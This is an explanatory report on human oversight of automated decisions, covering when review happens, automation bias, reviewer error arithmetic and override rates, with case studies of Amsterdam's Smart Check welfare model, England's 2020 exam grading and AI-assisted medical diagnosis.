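# Human intervention before and after AI decisions: when review happens and how much it can change

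## The points at which a person can intervene, and how to measure the effect

Human oversight of AI means having people examine, correct or stop what an automated system recommends or decides. Banks, hospitals, courts, welfare offices and armies use such systems to rank risks and choose actions, and many keep a person in the process as a safeguard. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns somebody to monitor a system and step in when it creates a risk. By their definition, oversight works to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can also increase harm, since a person who steps in may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

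People can intervene before an organisation starts using a system, before an individual recommendation takes effect, or after a decision has reached the person it concerns. The timing determines what they can know about the case and how much they can still change. Evidence on what they then do is mixed. Some reviewers accept nearly everything, others reject good advice, and sometimes extensive review leaves errors about as common as before.

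### One loan application, three points of intervention

Suppose a bank uses a model that reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal, and a woman applies for a loan to buy a delivery van.

Pre-deployment review happens before she applies, perhaps a year before. Staff run the model on old applications, look at whom it would have refused, and may change it or decide against using it. Choices at this stage can make a large difference. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues built models to predict which borrowers would repay the most in a lending game. A version that used the borrowers' gender and nationality was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a version without them. Whoever chooses between such versions changes how every later applicant is treated, without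 knowing anything about this woman and her van.

In review before effect, a loan officer reads the applicant's file after the model has recommended refusal but before the bank sends its answer. The officer may know something that was not in the model's data, for instance that the applicant has just signed a contract with a large customer. The officer can then approve the loan instead, which changes the outcome only for that applicant.

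When a review happens after the decision takes effect, the bank has already refused the applicant. She may appeal and send in the contract herself, or an auditor may happen to pick her file in a sample of old refusals. The reviewer may now have more time and her side of the story. But her customer may have gone elsewhere while she had no van, and reversing the refusal would not undo that loss.

Writers on oversight often sort these moments into "ex ante" (beforehand) and "ex post" (afterwards), but they disagree about which event separates the two. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, chooses deployment. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), "ex-ante" oversight happens before anyone uses the system, and the loan officer's check is "real-time" oversight. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Xia, Tomaino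 and colleagues, 2023), whose experiments also concern a bank loan, uses the moment the decision reaches the applicant, so the officer's check is "ex-ante" and only an appeal is "ex-post". Gaudeul and colleagues use "ex-ante" as the EDPS does, but put both the officer's check and the appeal under "ex-post".

| Point of intervention | EDPS | Xia and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
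| Pre-deployment review | ex-ante | not discussed | ex-ante |
| Review before effect | real-time | ex-ante | ex-post |
| Review after effect | post-decision audit, sampling | ex-post | ex-post |

So the same officer reading the same file is doing ex ante review in one paper and ex post review in another. "Ex ante" is clear only if the writer specifies whether it means before deployment or before a single decision takes effect.

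The EDPS regards review before a decision takes effect as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still prevent the harm. It is wary of sampling past decisions, which finds errors only after people have suffered them and may never find errors in files outside the sample. But sampling, unlike an appeal, can support what Gaube and colleagues call a "systemic" layer of oversight, in which developers watch a system's results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. An audit of this year's refusals can therefore improve decisions for next year's applicants, though it comes too late to help this year's.

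### Automation bias

How the loan officer responds to the model's recommendation depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. The officer commits an error of commission by refusing a loan because the model recommended it, even though the payslips in the file show ample income. The officer commits an error of omission by failing to check a forged document because the model didn't flag it.

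In the classic measurement, which used a simulated cockpit, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computerised monitoring aid with people who had only their instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, 100 events required them to press a button. Half of the students had the aid, which announced events and displayed directives for responding to them. It failed to announce six events, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

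Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3%. Students with it missed 2.44, or 41%. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, about 65%. One student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Excessive trust in the aid does not explain these errors very well, because the students on average put its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%. Students who believed the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both sorts. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. But they did worst when it was wrong, which is when a reviewer is supposed to be useful.

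The participants in that study were students working for course credit, who also had a joystick to operate. Professional pilots have done no better in at least one simulator study. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

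Skitka tested remedies for automation bias with another 144 students. Instructing them to verify every directive made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six false directives, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but the teaching did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce.

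The results may be patchy partly because "automation bias" covers two different failures. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which they have seen the evidence and follow the machine anyway. More time might help an officer who never opened the payslips, but it would do little for one who read them and concluded that the model must be right. Weak automation bias is close to what researchers call complacency, which *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews together with automation bias. The review found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as the joystick did.

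Both forms require that contrary evidence was available. If the file contains only the model's score, an officer who accepts a wrong score lacks information but has not shown bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Training cannot fix a review that fails because officers lack documents or time.

Anchoring is a related effect in which people shift their estimates towards the first number they see, whether it came from a computer, a colleague or a dice roll. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the case may notice mainly the facts that fit it, even without any special respect for computers. The usual countermeasure is to change the order of work. Cognitive forcing, for example, makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's.

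Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may discount its advice even when it outperforms them. The same group of reviewers can show both tendencies. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from a model that used gender and nationality, some from a model that ignored both, and some got none. The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. The discriminatory model swayed their choices, but they also overrode the fair one to satisfy their own preferences, so it is hard to say whether they trusted AI too much or too little.

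### What a reviewer needs

An older argument holds that better reviewers cannot solve the problem, because the job itself makes no sense. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the task of monitoring an automated industrial plant "impossible". Engineers automate a process because the computer controls it better than the operator does, and then they ask the operator to make sure that the computer is controlling it well. If the engineers can specify the decision fully, the computer will take more factors into account, more accurately and faster than any person, so the operator cannot check its work in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, there is little reason to trust it to assess the result.

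Even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so a former expert who takes over in an emergency may by then be a beginner. Operators need time to understand what the process is doing, too. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone called in by an alarm has to act on very little information.

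The argument is strongest where the person sees only what the machine sees. A loan officer who can call the applicant has evidence the model lacked, and can catch an error even if the model is better at statistical prediction. Officers also handle a stream of cases, which holds their attention better than watching a control panel where nothing happens, though a hundred correct recommendations in a row may dull it about as much. Bainbridge's remedies included regular practice at manual control, and computers that use methods and work at a speed an operator can follow, even if this makes them less efficient.

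Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for a person to reduce risk. The person needs causal power, meaning that their action changes the outcome; a stop button with a loose wire gives them none. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. They need self-control, which they can lose through exhaustion or in a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. They also need fitting intentions, because a racist who oversees university admissions may meet the other three conditions and still not reduce the risk of discrimination.

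Our loan officer could fail on any of these counts. The bank may let officers make the model's decisions stricter but not more lenient, or show them a score without reasons. It may have them review cases at the end of a ten-hour shift, or reward them for a low default rate, which encourages them to refuse loans. In interviews after Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Sterz and colleagues point out that requiring reviewers to justify every override may make them more careful, or may discourage them from overriding.

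By the same account, anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Conversely, an officer who had ninety seconds and no authority to approve was not responsible for the error, even if the employer's job description assigned that responsibility. European and British law have their own tests of when human involvement counts. The four conditions are also matters of degree, and meeting them does not show whether a bank's officers remove more errors than they add, so the bank has to count both.

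### Counting errors before and after review

Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. The correct-override rate *d* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate *f* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Skitka's students, who obeyed 65% of the false directives, had a *d* of about 0.35.

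Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The only possible answers are approve and refuse, so overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, and all errors are treated as equally serious.

After review before effect, some of the AI's own errors remain, namely those the reviewer let through: *e*(1 − *d*). The reviewer has also turned some right answers into wrong ones: (1 − *e*)*f*. Together they give

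error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review the error rate would have been *e*. Review therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds:

*e* · *d* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, and *d* has to exceed 19*f*. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, *d* has to exceed 99*f*, so even a reviewer who catches every error (*d* = 1) does net harm by overriding more than about one in 99 of the right answers. The required ratio of *d* to *f* rises as the AI improves, while the reviewer probably gets worse, because long stretches without an error cause the inattention that Bainbridge described.

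The requirement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If letting one of the AI's errors through does ten times as much harm as adding a new one, the requirement at a 1% error rate drops from 99*f* to 9.9*f*. This can justify keeping a reviewer on a very accurate system whose rare mistakes are serious.

Now take 10,000 loan decisions and an AI that gets 500 of them wrong. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

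| Arrangement (illustrative) | AI errors corrected | New errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Review before effect, *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.02 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Review before effect, *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.01 | 400 | 95 | 195 |
| Review after effect, 10% of errors contested, 80% of those reversed | 40 | 0 | 460 |

A bank pays a reviewer to check 10,000 AI decisions, 500 of which are wrong. If the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors (*d*) and wrongly overrides 2% of the right answers (*f*), the review removes 200 errors but adds 190, leaving 490. Doubling *d* and halving *f* would leave 195 errors.

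How much review can change after a decision takes effect depends on the contest rate, the share of decisions that people challenge, and the reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that the reviewer changes. Here the people affected contest 50 of the 500 errors and win 40 times, which leaves 460 errors. That is fewer than the 490 left by the weak reviewer, and it took 50 readings rather than 10,000. But the comparison overstates the benefit of appeals because it assumes that nobody successfully challenges a correct decision. Each of the 40 people also lived with the wrong decision for a while, and some of the harm may have outlasted the reversal. Appeals also can't correct loans that the bank should have refused, because the people who received them don't appeal.

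Pre-deployment review can lower *e*, the AI's error rate. If testing reduces it from 5% to 4%, the AI makes a hundred fewer errors before anyone reviews a file. The loan officer must then correct a larger share of the AI's errors for review to reduce the total, more than 24*f* instead of 19*f*.

People who review AI advice do not always improve on the AI's accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time, so *d* had only to exceed about 3.3*f* for review to improve accuracy. When correct advice contradicted a person's first answer, the person adopted it just 34% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, the person kept that answer 80% of the time. Correct contradictions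 made up 21% of all cases and wrong ones 13%. Multiplying these averages suggests that people wrongly rejected the AI's answer in about 14 cases of every hundred and rightly rejected it in about ten. On this estimate, they did worse overall than if they had simply accepted the AI's answer, although in some of the datasets people with advice beat the AI alone.

These people tended to resist advice, while Skitka's students tended to follow it, but both groups were bad at telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues got better results with a method that doesn't require anyone to make that distinction. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in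 22% to 49% of cases.

It would be tempting to tell the weak reviewer in the loan example to be more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, shows why this can go badly wrong. It separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, from the criterion, how much evidence the person wants before acting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-written work. In the notation used here,

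sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(*d*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. The reviewer with *d* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.02 has a sensitivity of 1.8. Suppose suspicion alone raises *d* to 0.8 while sensitivity stays where it was. Then *f* climbs to about 0.17. The reviewer now corrects 400 errors and adds roughly 1,600, and the bank ends up with about 1,700 wrong decisions where the unaided AI made 500. To reach 0.8 and 0.01, the reviewer needs a sensitivity of almost 3.2. That takes better evidence or more skill, and no amount of exhortation will produce it. A bank that praises its officers for errors caught, and never counts the good recommendations they spoiled, is paying for suspicion.

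### Reading an override rate

Most organisations do not know *d* or *f*, but they can easily count the override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers override, rightly or wrongly. People often treat a low rate as proof that the human check is a rubber stamp. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS concludes that such agreement may reflect trust but raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was.

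An override rate can raise questions about a reviewer, but it cannot settle them. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer overrides only 2% of its recommendations. An override rate of 5% could come from a perfect reviewer of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, or from someone who overrides one file in twenty at random. In 10,000 such cases, the perfect reviewer leaves no errors, while the random one leaves 950, nearly twice the 500 the AI made alone. The two reviewers in the loan example have similar override rates, 3.9% and just under 5%, but one leaves two and a half times as many errors as the other.

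A high override rate is no more informative, since it may mean a vigilant reviewer, a poor AI or a reviewer who dislikes using AI. Adding accuracy figures helps, but *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement together do not show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people need before they decide.

To measure *d* and *f*, an organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong, and its ordinary records may never contain this information. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but not whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An organisation can get around this by planting cases with known answers. Airport security uses software that projects fictitious threats into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener notices them. If the only planted cases were errors, the test would measure only *d*, and a screener who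 flagged every bag would score well. To measure *f* as well, the test needs cases in which the machine is right but looks wrong.

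## Review before deployment: Amsterdam's welfare model and England's 2020 exam grades

Amsterdam wanted to use a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. To measure the model's errors first, the city ran it on recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, also tested its method on past data before using it to grade students in 2020. Both organisations were satisfied enough to go ahead, but abandoned their methods soon after using them on real people.

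### Choosing whom to investigate in Amsterdam

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and may refer it to investigators. They can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for the money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures a city adviser gave for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out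 of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

Smart Check predicted whether an application was worth investigating, whether for fraud or an honest mistake. It calculated a score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a kind of machine learning that lets people see how much each fact adds to the score. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any prejudice in them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

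The first organised objection came from the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the committee in late 2021, and in March 2022 the committee asked them to stop. It argued that processing everyone's personal data this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. The developers responded by removing age and some other variables from the model, but they went on building it, although the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, calls citizen participation "crucial" to the development phase. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, while elected councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

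### The bias test and the reweighting

To test for bias, the city first had to decide what to count. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
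| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The measures conflict because the share of applicants worth investigating differed between the two groups in the data. The figures imply that it was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. When those shares differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot produce equal results for both groups on all four measures. The shares depended on investigators' judgement, so their bias may explain part of the difference.

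On the city's chosen measure, the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

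The developers tried to fix the model by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been worth investigating and more weight to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, but other inputs could indirectly indicate it. Reweighting weakened the connection between those inputs and a high score.

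This worked in that the model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But it did not narrow the gap between men and women, and it widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The nationality gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that even if the model treated migrants fairly overall, it might still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find.

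The city was more optimistic. Its tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city also stated in *Researchworthiness*, a public Algorithm Register entry about Smart Check, that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What the pilot found

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, although Lighthouse Reports dates its start to June. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, according to Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, an article on legal protection against risk profiling. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. One employee used a six-question checklist to decide whether a flagged application deserved more scrutiny, another investigated it if so, and a third made the final decision. The pilot therefore included human review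 before decisions took effect, and it also included training against automation bias.

The model flagged about 26% of applications, while the old process had flagged around 7% of beneficiaries. The two populations are not quite the same, but the difference suggests that the new process flagged people much more often. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, a far higher share than in real life.

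The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many applicants are worth investigating. The first model caught about 44% of the Dutch applicants who were worth investigating and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. If 470 of 1,000 people are worth investigating, it would produce roughly 209 correct flags and 137 wrong ones. If only 70 are, it would produce roughly 31 correct flags and 240 wrong ones. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags.

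The bias was harder to explain. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Reweighting was meant to remove a bias against migrants, but in live use the model became biased in the same direction as the caseworkers.

The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. According to it, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a case worth investigating barely changed, which would mean more people were wrongly flagged. Neither comparison is very reliable, because Smart Check had completely replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so nobody was screening the same applications the old way. With only 408 flags divided between groups,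 a gap of 22% could also be partly due to chance.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The project's manager wanted about another year of testing. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much bias is acceptable. The decision also sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

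That month, De Zwart had given the city a better reason to stop, advising that it hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. If the model found problems no more reliably than caseworkers did, it offered little benefit to justify that risk or the roughly €500,000 the city estimated it had spent.

### Grading students who had not sat an exam

In March 2020 the British government closed England's schools because of the pandemic and cancelled the summer exams. These included A-levels, which students take at about 18 and which largely determine their university places. Before anyone had chosen a formula for calculating grades, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, as far as possible.

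The resulting "algorithm" was a statistical procedure, not machine learning. People wrote its rules, and someone with the data and enough time could have calculated a school's grades by hand.

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved. They also ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual then worked out how many of each grade the school should get, starting from its results in that subject, usually over the previous three years. It adjusted these for whether this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16. For each grade, the formula was

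share this year = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's past students who got that grade, *q* is the share predicted for this year's students from their GCSE results and national patterns, and *p* is the same prediction for the past students. The term *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose GCSE results Ofqual could match.

Suppose 20% of a school's past students got an A in history. National patterns predict 24% for this year's students and 21% for the earlier ones, and Ofqual has GCSE results for 90% of the class. The share of As is 20 + 0.9 × (24 − 21) = 22.7%, or about seven students in a class of 30. Ofqual assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, then gave students notional marks and adjusted the grade boundaries to keep national results in line with earlier years.

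In a class of 30, Ofqual's formula used the teachers' ranking of their students but ignored the grades they had proposed. Where a school had five or fewer students in a subject, there was too little data for the formula, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades. For between five and 15 students, it combined the teachers' grades with the formula's. Small classes were more common in private schools, and teachers' grades tended to be generous. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

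The method was hardest on students who were unlike their school's past students. If nobody at a school had received an A* in three years, even the best mathematician in its history might not get one, because the formula might not allocate the school any. Her teachers could rank her first, but they couldn't add an A* to the school's allocation.

### What outsiders could see, and how the grades fell

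Ofqual consulted the public on its general approach in April and received more than 12,000 responses. The Royal Statistical Society offered two fellows as advisers. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which the society feared would stop them commenting on the method for years, and they did not join. In July the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Ofqual released an outline that month and the full details on results day, when it was too late for outsiders to change anything.

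Those details included discouraging test results. On data from 2019, the method reproduced students' exact A-level grades at best about two thirds of the time, depending on the subject. This overstated its likely accuracy in 2020, because the test used rankings from real exam results, while teachers in 2020 had to guess the rankings. Ofqual also compared groups of students, for instance by sex, ethnicity and deprivation, and found no evidence that the method had introduced systematic bias, but such comparisons cannot detect a wrong grade given to an individual student like the mathematician.

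Students got their results on 13 August. Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Many of the teachers' grades were too high, since using them all would have increased the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. But nobody can say which of the lowered grades were wrong, because the exams that might have shown this never took place.

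Ofqual had planned to allow only narrow appeals. A school could appeal over wrong data or a mistake in procedure. After a late change, it could also appeal if its past results were a poor guide to that year's students. Students could not appeal directly or contest the teachers' ranking. Two days before the results, Williamson promised that students could also use their marks from mock exams. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August it dropped the formula and announced that every student would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

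### How much an early decision can change

Review before deployment can change things that a later reviewer of a single case cannot. Ministers could have given Ofqual a different target, such as getting as many individual grades right as possible, and accepted some grade inflation as a result. Amsterdam changed its data when it dropped age, and it could have changed its threshold. England and Amsterdam could each have decided not to use their method at all. The EU's AI Act will legally require some checks of this kind for high-risk systems.

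Groot Wassink's decision to stop Smart Check affected every future welfare applicant in a city with about 35,000 recipients, although the pilot had scored fewer than 1,600 applications. An employee using the six-question checklist could spare people an investigation only one at a time.

These cases don't support the conclusion that intervening earlier always changes more. Before the pilot, Amsterdam had consulted widely and tested for bias, and had found the model fairer and more accurate than its staff. Only using the model on real applications contradicted that finding, or at least cast doubt on it. In England the largest correction came four days after the results, when one announcement raised roughly 280,000 A-level grades. The same announcement covered GCSE grades, which students were due to receive three days later, so those grades were reviewed before they took effect.

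England could make such a large correction so late for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. All the students got their results on the same morning, so they could see that they shared a complaint, whereas people in Australia's Robodebt scheme received their debt notices separately. Teachers had also already submitted grades for every student, so Ofqual had a complete set of replacements. Even so, some universities had filled their courses by then. UCAS, the university admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now had the grades for it.

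The people who warned Amsterdam and Ofqual beforehand were often right about the risks, but they had no results from live use to prove it and no power to stop either system. A pilot can produce those results while exposing relatively few people. Amsterdam's pilot would have produced better evidence if caseworkers had kept screening the same applications without seeing the model's scores. Ofqual could hardly have tried its formula on a few schools first, because every student needed a grade that summer, but it could have shown schools their calculated grades in July and asked which ones looked absurd.

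## Medical diagnosis: judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Officials in Amsterdam and England had to decide whether to use a system at all. A doctor who uses a diagnostic AI has the narrower job of checking its answer for one patient before treatment begins, which is review before effect. Researchers can study this kind of review closely in medicine because they can give doctors old cases and compare the doctors' answers with diagnoses that experts have already settled. They can also vary when the doctor sees the AI's answer. In AI-first review, the doctor sees it before forming a judgement, and in AI-second review, the doctor sees it only after recording one.

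### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a category in BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying what a breast image shows. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

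| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher. Even they got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

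All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the 40 mammograms right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 70% right.

It is harder to say how many of the errors the AI's suggestions caused. As the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not compare the radiologists with colleagues reading without AI, and some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been difficult. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found that doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its answers. The AI ran in the background for some doctors, and when it was wrong, they made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Doctors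 who could see its answers did so in 29 of 51 (57%), but the difference could be due to chance.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) supports the idea that experience protects people from an AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked at the same brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's mark. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

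Doctors can also miss things because the AI did not flag them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided. They caught 39% when they used an AI that failed to mark those cancers.

Both mammogram experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see. AI support seems to help in ordinary screening. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. Doctors may react badly to wrong suggestions and still do better overall if those suggestions are rare.

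### Why judging first might help

The usual explanation for these errors is anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. Psychologists measure it when the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI. If an expert first said 30%, saw the AI's estimate of 50% and settled on 40%, the AI's estimate would have a weight of 0.5. Using a statistical model based on this idea, the researchers found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that time pressure increased its influence. Giving advice this much weight is often sensible, and the experts did better with the AI overall. But in about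 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice.

Cognitive forcing began as a way to reduce diagnostic errors unrelated to AI. Doctors often have the knowledge they need and still settle too quickly on the wrong diagnosis. Medical educators had tried to prevent this by teaching doctors about bias. Cognitive forcing instead interrupts the doctor at the moment of decision, for instance with a checklist, a compulsory pause or a requirement to rule out an alternative.

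Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants a series of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

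When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion right away agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the cognitive forcing groups. But cognitive forcing did not make people more accurate overall. Those groups found the right ingredient in 57% of meals, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestion right away. These figures imply that the cognitive forcing groups did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which nearly cancelled out the benefit when it was wrong. Even with cognitive forcing, people who saw a wrong suggestion found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% on the same meals for people without any AI.

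The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports slowing people down as much as it supports making them answer first. Stronger support for answering first comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) found the effect described in its title in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers.

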